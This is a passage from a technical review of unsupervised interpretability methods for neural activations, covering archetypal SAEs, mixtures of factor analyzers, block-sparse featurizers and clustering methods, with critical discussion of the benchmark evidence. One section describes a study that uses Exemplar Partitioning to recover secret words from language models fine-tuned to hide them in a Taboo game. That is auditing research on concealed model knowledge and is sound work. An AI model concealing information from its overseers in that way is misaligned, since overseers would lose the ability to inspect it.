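Fel and colleagues centre the data before learning the dictionary. In the example with three colours and two languages, the average of "red English" and "red French" is then red minus the average colour, because the languages cancel. Without centring, the average would also include half of each language. With centred data, an archetypal dictionary can therefore contain separate atoms for colours and languages. It can also contain an atom for "red French", which is itself a data point, so the constraint does not remove the incentive to merge colour and language.

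The training data for one of the models contained over 250 million activations, so W would be far too large if it had one column per activation. Fel and colleagues therefore ran k-means and used 32,000 centroids as the rows of C, which worked more reliably than the alternatives they tried, such as picking out unusual points.

Centroids have a drawback, which is that averaging pulls them away from the edges of the data. Suppose that activations lie in a plane at angles from 0° to 90°, and the outermost centroids are at 10° and 80°. The entries of the code can't be negative, so no combination of atoms reaches an activation at 5°. The relaxed version of the method fixes this by giving each atom a small correction of its own:

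D = WC + Λ

where a setting δ limits the size of Λ.

The main comparison used DINOv2, a vision model, and dictionaries of 2,000 atoms. Stability here is the average cosine similarity between matched atoms from runs with different seeds.

| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| ReLU SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Convex NMF, an older method that also builds atoms from data | 55.5% | 0.93 |
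| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

Stability improves greatly, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. Part of the improvement may come from the initialization, though. In the published pseudocode, each atom starts as a copy of one centroid, in a fixed order. If two runs share their centroids, they start with identical dictionaries, whereas two ordinary SAEs start from different random weights. Rerunning k-means with a new seed for every run would be a stricter test of stability.

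Fel and colleagues ran two other experiments to test whether the atoms are meaningful. In the first, they looked for the atom most similar to each direction that an image classifier uses to recognise a class. With 32,000 atoms on the ViT model, the average similarity was 0.50 for the relaxed archetypal SAE with the largest δ they tried, and 0.29 for TopK. In the second, they made collages of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20, and tested whether a single latent could detect each object. Archetypal SAEs were right about 95% of the time on DINOv2, compared with 81% for TopK. A detector that always answers "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, so the 81% is less impressive than it sounds.

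All of these tests were on vision models. They don't show that the method would make a language model's dictionary equally stable.

### SAEs with 5 to 50 latents

An SAE with very few latents can also act as a clustering method. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used such SAEs to sort the reasoning steps of nine "thinking models". These models are trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

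They collected about 430,000 sentences of reasoning from each model's answers to exam questions and averaged the activations within each sentence. Then they trained TopK SAEs with 5 to 50 latents, three of which could be active per sentence. An ordinary SAE has more latents than the activation has dimensions, but these SAEs have far fewer, so they can keep only the broadest differences between sentences.

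Venhoff and colleagues call this subspace clustering. There are 455 ways to choose three of the 15 latents, so the SAE assigns each sentence to one of up to 455 overlapping subspaces. In later steps, they use only each sentence's strongest latent as its category, which gives 15 ordinary clusters.

To choose the number of latents, they proceeded as follows:

1. Train SAEs with 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 latents, at six layers of each model.
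2. For each latent, show a language model 100 sentences that activate it most strongly and 100 random sentences from its cluster, and ask for a title and a description.
3. Have another language model judge how reliably the descriptions identify new sentences, how well sentences fit their assigned category, and how many pairs of categories serve different functions.
4. Average the three scores and look for the size beyond which they stop improving much.

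Scores rose with dictionary size but began to level off at about 10 to 20 latents, or earlier for some models. The final dictionaries had 5 to 15 latents. This choice depends on the language model judges, which agreed only moderately with people (roughly 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement).

For the smallest model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B, the ten categories include doing arithmetic, rearranging equations, defining symbols, stating a known formula, announcing the next step and declaring an answer. Larger models also had categories for restating the problem and for checking their own reasoning. These are plausible reasoning steps, but another of the ten, "Legal Findings and Conclusions", looks more like a subject from the exam questions. A person also labelled 15 categories from another model without seeing the automatic labels. Eight of the person's labels matched the automatic ones, six matched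 partly and one did not match. The person tended to name the subject matter where the language model named a reasoning function, so part of the difference between "topic" and "mechanism" may come from how the categories were labelled.

The clusters seem stable across seeds. Venhoff and colleagues trained a 15-latent SAE with five seeds, and on average 93.3% of the latents had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7. However, they also report that decoder directions within a dictionary were often nearly identical, with similarities close to 1. If that was true of this SAE, even a wrong match could easily pass the threshold. The matched latents had an average similarity of 0.89, so this SAE's directions may have been less alike. Comparing the matches with randomly paired latents would show whether they are better than chance.

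Evidence suggests that the categories are useful for steering as well as description. Venhoff and colleagues trained a steering vector for each category and added it to a base model (the model before reasoning training) whenever the thinking model's SAE indicated that category. For models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the gap between the base model and the thinking model on mathematics problems. In two models tested more closely, the figure fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28% when the category was chosen at random. The categories therefore help determine which steering vector to use. But the steering vectors are not the SAE's own decoder directions, and the experiment doesn't show whether plain k-means would have found equally useful categories.

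### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, put clusters at the centre of the decomposition. They use a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s that divides activation space into regions and gives each region a small set of directions of its own. An activation in region k has the form

x = μₖ + zWₖ + noise

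where μₖ is the region's centroid, Wₖ has one direction per row, and z says how far to move along each direction. These directions are called loadings. The model assumes that the entries of z are independent and follow a bell curve with variance 1. The noise can be larger in some entries of the activation than in others, but is the same in every region.

Each region is therefore a stretched cloud around a centroid. Its covariance matrix, which describes the cloud's shape, is

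Cₖ = WₖᵀWₖ + Ψ

where Ψ holds the noise variances. If region k contains a share πₖ of all activations, the probability density of an activation is

p(x) = Σ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ)

where N is the density of a multidimensional bell curve. The *responsibility* of a region for an activation is the region's share of this sum:

rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / p(x)

A point's responsibilities add up to 1 and replace k-means' rule of choosing the nearest centroid. The results can differ. Suppose region A is centred at (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 4 from east to west and 1 from north to south, while region B is centred at (6, 4) with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. The point (6, 0) is closer to B's centroid, so k-means assigns it to B. But it is only 1.5 standard deviations from A's centre and 4 from B's. If the regions are equally common, A's responsibility for the point is 99.6%.

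#### Training and the regions it finds

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 MFAs on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, at two layers each, with roughly 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten loadings per region. They ran K-means on a sample of 4 million activations to get the starting centroids, and initialized the loadings at random. They then used gradient descent to adjust the centroids, loadings, noise and region shares together to maximize the likelihood of 100 million activations.

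Training took longer when it started from fully random centroids instead of k-means centroids, and it often reached a poor solution in which the centroids were all about equally far apart. This comparison doesn't show whether two runs find the same regions.

Some regions are narrow and others are broad. One narrow region in Llama contains the word "National" in different contexts. Moving an activation towards the region's centroid makes words such as "Museum" and "Championship" more likely, and one of the region's loadings promotes "League" and "Football". A broad region covers films and television, and has loadings that promote words for fantasy, sitcoms or spy stories. Using more regions made them narrower, especially in Gemma.

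The regions split single concepts into several parts, as SAE latents do. Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions and asked a language model whether each one shared a theme with its three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour shared the theme for 61% of the regions, and all three did for 20%. The concept "emotions", for example, is spread across several regions with themes such as happiness and surprise, so finding the whole concept may still require a second round of clustering.

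#### Why no single loading has a meaning of its own

Take a region with two loadings, w₁ and w₂. Replace them with

(w₁ + w₂)/√2 and (w₁ − w₂)/√2

and WₖᵀWₖ stays exactly the same. The region therefore gives every activation the same probability as before, and nothing in the data favours one pair over the other. The same is true of any rotation of ten loadings. The entries of z offer no help either, since the model assumes that they follow a round cloud, which looks the same after rotation.

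Training can therefore identify the subspace that the loadings span and how the activations spread within it, but not the individual loadings. Choosing the loadings by a rule, such as listing the directions of greatest spread first, would not guarantee one concept per direction. The "football" loading above is an example of what the subspace contains, and another run could find the same subspace with "football" divided between two loadings. For this reason, Shafran and colleagues present such examples as qualitative evidence.

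### RAVEL and MCQA

Shafran and colleagues used two tasks from an existing benchmark to test whether MFAs can locate a particular piece of information inside a model. The first, RAVEL, is also part of SAEBench, and here it covers a city's continent, country and language. In the second, MCQA, the method must change the model's internal representation of which position holds the right answer to a multiple-choice question.

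Labelled examples determine which of each method's units to change, even when the units come from unsupervised training. The table gives accuracy in percent. DAS is fully supervised and learns the relevant subspace from labels.

| Model | Task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
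| | MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| | MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

MFAs beat SAEs on all eight tasks, and principal component analysis (PCA) on seven. To see where the information lay, Shafran and colleagues repeated the Gemma tests using only the centroids. Accuracy on RAVEL hardly changed (86%, 64% and 59%), but on MCQA it fell from 80% to 39%. A city's continent seems to determine the region, while the position of the right answer shows up as variation within a region.

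The benchmark runs didn't use the large MFAs, so these results are weaker evidence about those models than they appear to be. Shafran and colleagues instead fitted separate small MFAs to the benchmark's own training data, with 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA. The SAEs had no such specialised training.

They also tried a factor analyzer with only one region, which does no clustering. It did as well as the MFA on RAVEL, so the MFA's advantage over SAEs there can't come from dividing the space into regions. It may come from the specialised training data instead.

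On MCQA, the single factor analyzer reached only 35%, possibly because it had just 25 or 50 directions rather than because it lacked local regions. Shafran and colleagues take the low score as support for local regions, but PCA has none either, and it reached 78% on Gemma and 74% on Llama, where it beat the MFA.

### Steering towards a centroid

A centroid is a location, not a direction to add, so Shafran and colleagues steer by moving the activation part of the way towards it:

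new x = (1 − α)x + αμₖ

They sampled 250 regions or latents per method and layer, and had each model continue the words "I think that" at 15 steering strengths. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text matched the concept's description and how fluent it was. The final score combines the two ratings at the best strength.

MFAs scored higher than SAEs in most settings, with a median score about twice as high on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at layer 8 of Llama. Two supervised methods did better than both MFAs and SAEs: prompting the model to discuss the concept, and ReFT-r1, which learns a steering direction from labelled examples.

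The size of the advantage over SAEs is less certain than the medians suggest. In a smaller test on one layer of Gemma, used to choose the steering formula, the average score was 0.24 for MFAs and 0.195 for SAEs, with standard deviations of about 0.2. Moving towards a centroid also removes part of the original activation, which may be why MFA-steered text was less fluent on Gemma. The rating depends on how well a description fits its unit, and a poor description lowers the score even if the steering works. Shafran and colleagues wrote new descriptions for the regions but took existing ones for the SAE latents from Neuronpedia, a public database.

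### Is 96% of an MFA's decomposition interpretable?

Shafran and colleagues measured the share of each decomposition that is interpretable, which averaged 0.96 for MFAs and 0.29 for SAEs. They split an activation's reconstruction into parts, judged whether each part was interpretable, and divided the total length of the interpretable parts by the total length of all parts. For an SAE, every active latent is a part. An MFA has only two parts, the centroid and the local offset zWₖ.

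The two methods were tested differently. An SAE latent passed if a language model judged its existing Neuronpedia description relevant to the token. The MFA's local offset needed no description written in advance. Graduate students looked at the ten activations in the region that were closest to the one being tested and the ten that were furthest from it. The offset passed if the activation shared a concept with its neighbours that was absent or much weaker in the distant group. Finding a common theme in ten similar texts is easier than matching a description fixed beforehand, and the students judged all ten loadings together. An SAE might also score much better if annotators compared texts with similar codes instead of checking latents one by one.

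The weighting by length probably favours MFAs too. A centroid contains whatever all the activations in its region have in common, including any offset shared by the entire layer. If the centroid has length 10 and the local offset has length 3, the decomposition scores 10/13, or 0.77, when annotators accept the centroid but reject the local offset. The centroid can pass easily if its region collects occurrences of one word. In the experiments with random networks, units that detected single tokens were easy to describe even though the model had learned nothing.

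The score also doesn't measure what a reconstruction leaves out. Even the largest MFA had a higher reconstruction error than the SAE at two of the four layers. In the results table, its error was lower at the other two, but according to the paper's text, SAEs were better throughout.

The comparison supports the claim that people can usually make sense of the two objects an MFA uses to describe an activation, while many of an SAE's active latents have descriptions that seem irrelevant to the text. It doesn't show that an MFA's units are three times as interpretable as an SAE's.

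### When an activation belongs to two clusters

An MFA assumes that each activation comes from one region. In the example with colours and languages, two regions are enough, one for English and one for French. Each centroid is a language plus the average colour, and a plane around it contains the three colours. The two planes represent all six activations exactly, but "red" appears twice, once in each plane, and nothing in the model connects the two.

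Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, demonstrated the problem on artificial activations, each the sum of points from a few known manifolds. They measured how much of each manifold's contribution a single unit of the method could reconstruct. The MFA recovered 38% of the variance on average. When two manifolds are active, the activation is the sum of their contributions, but the MFA can only average its regions because the responsibilities add up to 1. When they added the contributions of the MFA's subspaces instead of averaging them, recovery rose to 88%, which shows that the MFA had found roughly the right subspaces but combined them incorrectly.

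### Block-sparse featurizers

The method that Fel and colleagues propose keeps the sum but makes each atom a small subspace. A block-sparse featurizer (BSF) divides the code into blocks of, say, three entries. Block g has a code z_g and a set of directions D_g, and the reconstruction is

x̂ = Σ z_g D_g, over the k blocks with the largest ‖z_g‖

All the directions in a block switch on or off together. The length ‖z_g‖ indicates how strongly the concept is present, and the individual entries give the activation's position on the manifold. If the days of the week form a circle around the origin, one block with two directions can represent them all, using the same length and a different angle for each day. The entries must be allowed to be negative, because with a ReLU the block could represent only a quarter of the circle.

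Fel and colleagues trained three versions:

- The Vanilla BSF learns its encoder and decoder separately.
- The Grassmannian BSF keeps the directions in each block at right angles and uses the same directions in the encoder and decoder.
- The Group Lasso BSF replaces the fixed number of active blocks with a penalty on their lengths.

On the artificial data, all three recovered 93% to 97% of the variance, compared with 53% for a TopK SAE. The data have exactly the structure a BSF assumes, so this checks that the method works but is not evidence about real models.

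As with MFAs, the data determine only the subspace each block spans, not the individual directions within it, because rotating a block's directions and undoing the rotation in its code changes neither the reconstruction nor the length of the code. To interpret a block, Fel and colleagues apply PCA to its contributions and use the resulting axes instead of the learned directions.

Larger blocks always reconstruct more, so Fel and colleagues instead compared methods by how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks reduce the bits needed to list what is active. For example, identifying which 2 of 100 blocks are active takes 12.3 bits, while identifying which 6 of 300 separate latents are active takes 39.8. But larger blocks need more bits to specify the position inside each one. For DINOv3, a newer vision model, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest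 descriptions. Even blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

They also revisited a well-known case in the vision model InceptionV1, where different neurons respond to curves at different orientations. Different SAE latents likewise respond to different orientations, an example of shattering, while a single block covered all of them.

#### Concepts still split across blocks

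In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested the Grassmannian version on artificial data with 64 straight and 64 curved features, four of them active at a time. They compared it with an SAE of the same size, whose latents they also clustered after training. The figures are average R², the share of a feature's variance that the best-matching unit recovers.

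| Method | Features independent | Features correlated |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, latents clustered afterwards (two methods) | 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.41 and 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Clustering an SAE's latents after training works reasonably well when features are independent. But it relies on which latents are active together, so it confuses features that often occur together. In a direct comparison, the BSF, which groups directions during training, was not affected by this co-occurrence.

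The BSF still failed on some features. Many curved features split across two nearly orthogonal blocks, each representing part of the shape. Which features split varied with the seed, and every feature had a block to itself in at least one of ten runs. Giving the BSF exactly as many blocks as there were features did not help. In the opposite error, up to three unrelated straight features shared one three-dimensional block. Such a block is polysemantic, and because its axes are arbitrary, the training loss does nothing to separate the features within it.

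To reduce splitting, Jerpelea and Ananthram changed how the BSF chooses its active blocks. It considers the blocks from strongest to weakest and skips any whose subspace overlaps noticeably with one already chosen. Two blocks that share a feature can then no longer be active together, so each has to learn the whole feature and they become more alike. Once their overlap passes a second, higher threshold, the block that has been chosen more often keeps the feature permanently. On the correlated data, this raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. They developed the rule on artificial data. When they trained ordinary BSFs on two real vision models, most features were split among several blocks.

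#### Guiding the blocks with labels

Another way to keep a concept in one block is to say in advance what the concept is. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, did this for the Vanilla BSF on DINOv3, using photographs in which people had outlined objects from 75 categories. The outlines enter training twice:

1. Before training, the leading directions of the activations inside, say, all dog outlines become the starting directions of one block.
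2. During training, two extra loss terms reward a category's block for reconstructing the difference between the object and its background, and for being active on the object but not elsewhere.

Language models judged whether each block had a consistent meaning. They were given the six image regions that activated the block most strongly, arranged in three pairs, and judged whether each pair shared something specific, such as a type of object or a material. With 75 blocks, 93.4% of pairs passed this test for the guided version, compared with 59.9% for an ordinary BSF and 67.9% for a version with the extra loss terms but without the special starting directions. Most of the gain therefore depended on the starting directions or on how the guided version adjusts its loss weights during training.

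The seven training runs behind each average started from the same weights, so the results don't show how much the blocks would vary with the seed. Judging only the strongest responses misses anything a block responds to more weakly. Guidance also made reconstruction worse. With 4,096 blocks, the guided version explained 76.9% of the variance, compared with 80.4% for the ordinary one.

A larger drawback is that the method now needs a researcher to supply a list of objects, which may omit much of what a model represents. To test whether guidance also helps with concepts outside the list, Chang and Krutsylo guided training with only half of the categories. After training, they used labels to find the best block for each of the other categories. These blocks detected the object in 66.1% of the images that contained it, compared with 57.2% for an ordinary BSF, with about 5% false alarms in both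 cases.

The coherence scores are weaker evidence of such a benefit. With half of the categories guided, 79.9% of pairs across all 75 blocks shared a specific meaning. The average would have been 76.7% if half of the blocks had scored 93.4%, as in the fully guided version, and the other half 59.9%, as in an ordinary BSF. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from the blocks that received labels.

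## Clustering activations without decomposing them

A simpler approach than any of these hybrids is to cluster the activations without decomposing them. Each activation is assigned to one group instead of being written as a sum of parts. When concepts combine freely, clustering needs far more groups than sparse coding needs directions. But it takes little compute, and it does surprisingly well on some of the tests researchers use for SAEs.

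### Meaningful clusters in BERT

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, took about 210,000 word occurrences from news articles, leaving out function words and very common words. They used hierarchical clustering to sort BERT's final-layer activations for these words into 1,000 clusters. Three annotators examined 279 clusters chosen at random and judged 243 (87%) meaningful.

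Some clusters were finer than the usual grammatical categories. For example, decimal numbers used as percentages and those used for sums of money formed separate clusters, neighbours in the tree. Other clusters needed more than one label, such as one containing words that end in "est" and are superlative adjectives. The annotators accepted a cluster if its words shared any linguistic relation, so the 87% is not the share of clusters that represent a single concept.

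This kind of clustering compares every pair of activations. Dalvi and colleagues say it needs about 400 GB of memory for 200,000 activations, which rules out using it on the millions of activations that an SAE trains on.

In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the quality of hierarchical clustering while using fewer computing resources. Their method, VQLC, is close to k-means, but it learns the space in which it clusters. A small encoder transforms each activation, the method replaces the result with the nearest of about 400 learned vectors, and a decoder reconstructs the original activation from that vector. With 500,000 activations from a small Qwen model, VQLC took about 9 minutes and 2.5 GB of memory, while k-means took 7 minutes and 17.5 GB. Hierarchical clustering needed 229 GB for 200,000 activations and failed on larger samples.

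Yu and colleagues tested whether the clusters affect the model's predictions on classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They took the activation used for the prediction, removed the direction of its cluster's mean, and measured how much the model's confidence changed. In Llama-2-7B, the change was 0.03 to 0.12 with VQLC, 0.03 to 0.08 with hierarchical clustering and 0.01 to 0.05 with k-means. In RoBERTa, the three methods were within 0.02 of each other on every task.

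VQLC also had a larger effect than an SAE on all three tasks (0.44 against 0.34, 0.30 against 0.06, and 0.30 against 0.09). However, for the SAE, Yu and colleagues grouped tokens by their most active latent and removed each group's mean activation rather than the SAE's own decoder directions, so they were comparing two ways of clustering. The test also favors directions that mix concepts, because removing several concepts that affect the decision will usually change the model's confidence more than removing just one.

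### Exemplar Partitioning

Exemplar Partitioning (EP), a method from May 2026, clusters activations in a single pass. It uses leader clustering, a technique from the 1970s:

1. Subtract the average activation from every activation and scale the result to length 1. Only its direction now matters.
2. Measure the distances between many pairs of activations, using cosine similarity. Set the threshold at a low percentile p of these distances. With p = 1, only 1% of the pairs are closer together than the threshold.
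3. Go through a stream of text one activation at a time. If an existing exemplar lies within the threshold, the activation joins the region of the nearest one. Otherwise, it becomes the exemplar of a new region.
4. Stop when a whole batch of text, normally 128 passages of 128 tokens each, produces no new exemplars.

After that, any new activation belongs to the region of its nearest exemplar, even if it lies outside the threshold.

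Unlike a k-means centroid, an exemplar never moves, so one pass is enough. Each exemplar is a real activation, so a researcher can look up which text it came from and where. EP also keeps a running mean of each region's members. The mean is less affected by any single token and can serve as the region's direction, but EP doesn't use it to assign activations to regions.

The number of regions depends on the threshold and the text. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, p = 10 gave 203 regions and p = 1 gave 20,295. With the same threshold in layer 20, conversations produced 89 regions, mathematics 54 and code 42. The researcher still has to choose how fine the clusters should be, but doesn't set their number directly.

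A fixed threshold also lets regions differ greatly in size. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026), a study of speech, found that k-means tends to make clusters of similar size. This suits language badly because a few words are very common and most are rare. Methods that build clusters by merging or linking similar items recovered the words better. EP avoids k-means' tendency towards equal sizes, but it still assumes that each region surrounds one central point.

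Because EP scales every activation to length 1, it can't detect how strongly a concept is present if the model represents that strength by the activation's length.

### Finding concepts in AxBench

The best evidence for EP comes from AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built to compare ways of detecting concepts and steering models. For the detection test, they took 500 concept descriptions from the automatic labels of SAE latents. For each concept, they collected three kinds of text:

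- **Positive examples**, in which GPT-4o-mini answers an instruction and works the concept into its answer.
- **Negative examples**, in which the model under study answers unrelated instructions normally.
- **Hard negatives**, in which GPT-4o-mini uses a word related to the concept in a different sense. These appear only in the final test.

Each method gives every text a score for the concept. The measure is AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5. Each concept has 144 training texts and about 72 test texts.

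These are results for layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B:

| Method | What the labelled texts are used for | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | Learning a direction | 0.965 |
| Linear probe | Learning a direction | 0.946 |
| EP | Selecting a region | 0.937 |
| Word counts | Learning a weight for each word | 0.931 |
| SAE, best latent (SAE-A) | Selecting a latent | 0.911 |
| SAE, latent paired with the description | Nothing | 0.755 |

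EP builds its regions without labels but uses labels to select the region for each concept. The fair comparison is therefore with SAE-A, which selects its latents in the same way, and the gap between the two is only 0.026. The much lower score of 0.755 comes from using the latent each description originally belonged to. Wu and colleagues attribute this score partly to the descriptions, which often focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

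No SAE was available for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma being tested, so the comparison used one trained on activations from the base version. EP built its regions from the instruction-tuned version, which gave it another advantage and may partly explain its lead over SAE-A. An earlier version of the EP results gave a score of 0.881, below SAE-A, so the ranking also seems to depend on details of how the method is applied.

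Counting words does nearly as well as EP, without looking inside the model. Wu and colleagues say that this baseline exploits statistical patterns in AI-written text. These patterns likely arise in part because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples while Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives. A high score on AxBench shows that a method can pick out these texts, but is weak evidence that the method has found an abstract concept.

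EP's clearest advantage is that it needs much less data than the SAE. With p = 1, it built a dictionary of 5,796 regions from 3.6 million activations, while the SAE was trained on about 4 billion, roughly 1,100 times as many. With p = 0.5, EP needed 11.9 million activations for 18,674 regions, still about 335 times fewer than the SAE. The saving in computing power could be smaller or larger, because EP compares each activation with all the exemplars, while an SAE adjusts its weights. But a researcher could build several EP dictionaries at different thresholds and discard them, whereas training several trial SAEs would take a lot of resources.

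### How much does the region number preserve?

A region number discards nearly all the information in an activation. With 203 regions, the number takes at most 7.7 bits to record, while the original activation has 2,304 entries. The sparse probing test in SAEBench gives some idea of what information remains. It trains linear classifiers to recognise labels such as a person's profession, the topic of a news story or the language of a text. For EP, the test represents each text by the share of its tokens that falls in each region.

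The classifiers were 95.9% accurate with the full activations, 78.6% accurate with 203 regions, and about 87% accurate with 20,295 regions, which is 90.5% of the full accuracy. If texts with and without a label are equally common, guessing is right half the time, so the 20,295 regions preserve about 80% of the improvement over guessing.

This is a good result for such a simple code, and it makes sense given the labels in the test. A text's topic or language influences many of its tokens, so averaging over the whole text can recover that label even if each region number is a crude summary.

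Changing one particular fact is harder. On RAVEL, which uses facts such as a city's country, EP's 203-region dictionary scored at most 0.06 out of 1 for changing the intended fact. It scored about 0.5 for leaving other facts unchanged, which is easy for a method that changes very little. A coarse region may identify a token as a city, but the city's country is only one of many facts encoded in the activation. This test used the coarsest dictionary, so a finer one might do better.

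### Finding a hidden word

Another experiment used 21 language models that researchers had trained to play a version of the game Taboo. Each model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The experiment tested whether EP could find the secret word in each model's activations.

EP clustered activations from each trained model together with activations from the original model. Both models received the same prompts, and the activations came from just before the first word of the hint. Regions that contained activations from the trained model but none from the original were candidates for something training had added. EP interpreted each candidate by listing the tokens closest to its direction.

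In 19 of the 21 models, at least one candidate indicated the secret word. The word itself was among the top four tokens in 17 of those models. For example, the region for "moon" gave "moon" and "lunar". In the other two models, the tokens were only related to the word, such as "novels" for "book". EP failed for "rock" and "salt", even when the search included six more layers.

Producing the list of candidates didn't require knowing the secret, but choosing the best one did, and a researcher investigating a real model wouldn't know it. When the search was limited to the two regions that training had filled the most, the secret was among the top four tokens in only 13 models. In a smaller test, another language model tried to guess the secret using tokens from the fullest region. The tokens improved its guesses for "gold", "smile" and "moon" but made them worse for "chair" and "flag". For "chair",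 the tokens included words like "Sure" and "OK".

The result also depends on the layer. For "gold", the secret word was at or near the top of the list in layers 28 to 36, but more than 20,000 places down in layer 20. The experiment is still a good example of what unsupervised methods are for, since it produced a short list of differences without anyone specifying what to look for. But it is a favourable case, because the secret word is probably one of the most prominent things in the activation just before a hint.

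### Order decides where the boundaries fall

An exemplar is whichever activation arrives first in an uncovered part of the space. If the same text arrives in a different order, EP picks different exemplars and draws different boundaries. The greedy pooling of SAE latents described earlier has the same weakness.

To measure the effect of data order, EP's developer built five dictionaries from the same data in different orders at each of three thresholds. The Hungarian algorithm then matched regions between each pair of dictionaries by the cosine similarity of their means. A region's stability is its average similarity to its matches in the other dictionaries.

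The developer also proposed a score that predicts stability from a single dictionary:

D = log₁₀(n · c²)

where n is the number of activations in the region and c is its coherence, a measure of how closely their directions agree. A region with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.5 has a score of 2.4, while one with five members and a coherence of 0.9 has a score of only 0.6. The reasoning is that the mean of many similar activations changes little when a few join or leave.

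The rank correlation between D and stability was about 0.68 at all three thresholds. Most of this correlation comes from region size, because the number of members alone gave a correlation of 0.62 to 0.65. Stability had a slightly negative correlation with how close an exemplar lies to its region's mean. In an evenly filled part of the space, every exemplar is typical of its surroundings, but the boundaries between regions are arbitrary.

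The average similarity between partners was 0.80 to 0.83 in the top fifth of regions by D and 0.59 to 0.62 in the bottom fifth. These averages leave out regions with no partner, which are arguably the clearest failures. They also can't be compared directly with the stability figures for SAEs, because a region's mean is an average of many activations, while a decoder direction is learned in training.

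Ranking regions by D lets a researcher discard the least reliable ones without building a second dictionary. But because D depends so much on size, this also discards rare concepts.

### K-means on Qwen

Another experiment from 2026 applied ordinary k-means to one million activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researcher centred the activations, scaled them to length 1 and divided them into 64 clusters, then repeatedly split each cluster in two until there were 2,048. The researcher knew of no earlier work that used clustering to discover features in language models, though Dalvi and colleagues had done much the same with BERT, and Elman with a far smaller network.

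Even the 64 largest clusters were often recognisable, with groups for adjectives, place names and drug codes. A cluster of nouns split into physical things and social or abstract ones, and the physical things split again into objects and spaces. Other splits made less sense, such as one that divided the verbs but left "is", "was", "are" and "be" on both sides. At the finest level, the word "in" had separate clusters for its use after a verb, in medical text and at the start of a sentence.

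#### Real sets and decoys

To test the clusters, the researcher gave a language model two sets of 20 text snippets, each snippet with one token marked. In one set, all the snippets came from the same cluster, while in the other, each came from a different cluster. The model was asked to identify the single-cluster set. It was right about 97% of the time for clusters and 79% for latents from an SAE with 65,536 latents, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was almost perfect even with only 64 clusters.

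The researcher explains that the comparison favors clustering. The judge saw the 20 best examples from each cluster or latent. With 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 candidates, so those 20 were the top 0.01%. Each SAE latent had only about 39 candidates, so its 20 were roughly the top half and included many weak activations. Even with 2,048 clusters, 20 examples would be about the top 0.4%. Drawing examples from the same percentile for both methods would remove this advantage.

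The test also only measures whether a set is more uniform than a random mixture. A set of 20 occurrences of "in" would pass easily, and so would a set of 20 examples of red French text, although the second set combines two concepts.

The experiment had no random-network control and no comparison between seeds, both of which the researcher lists as future work. The control matters more, because k-means would probably group a random network's activations by token, much as SAE latents did in the study by Heap and colleagues, and a judge could recognise many of those groups. Without it, the 97% doesn't show that the clusters reflect anything the model learned.

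#### Replacing an activation with a centroid

The researcher also tested whether the centroids affect the model's output. In one example, the prompt ended in the Java code "import java", which the model would normally continue with the name of a Java library. The researcher replaced the activation at the last token with one that was the same distance from the average activation but pointed towards the centroid of a different cluster. That cluster collects the word "org" in similar lines of code. The model then continued as if the line had said "import org". In another example, the researcher inserted the centroid for a full stop in the middle of a sentence, and the model began a new sentence.

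These examples show that the model can use a centroid as a stand-in for a typical activation. They don't isolate a feature, because the intervention replaces the activation's whole direction. Copying any single activation from the "org" cluster might have had the same effect. With only two examples, it also isn't clear how often this works.

### Strong features hide weak ones

An activation usually contains several features, but the strongest one mostly determines which region it falls in. Suppose each centred activation is the sum of a strong feature of length 3 and a weak feature of length 1, and all the different features are at right angles to each other. Two activations that share only the strong feature have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and two that share only the weak feature have a similarity of 0.1.

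No threshold gives the weak feature a region of its own. With a threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, the regions follow the strong feature. Above 0.9, there is a separate region for every combination. At 0.1 or lower, a region can include everything that shares the exemplar's weak feature, but it also includes everything that shares its strong one.

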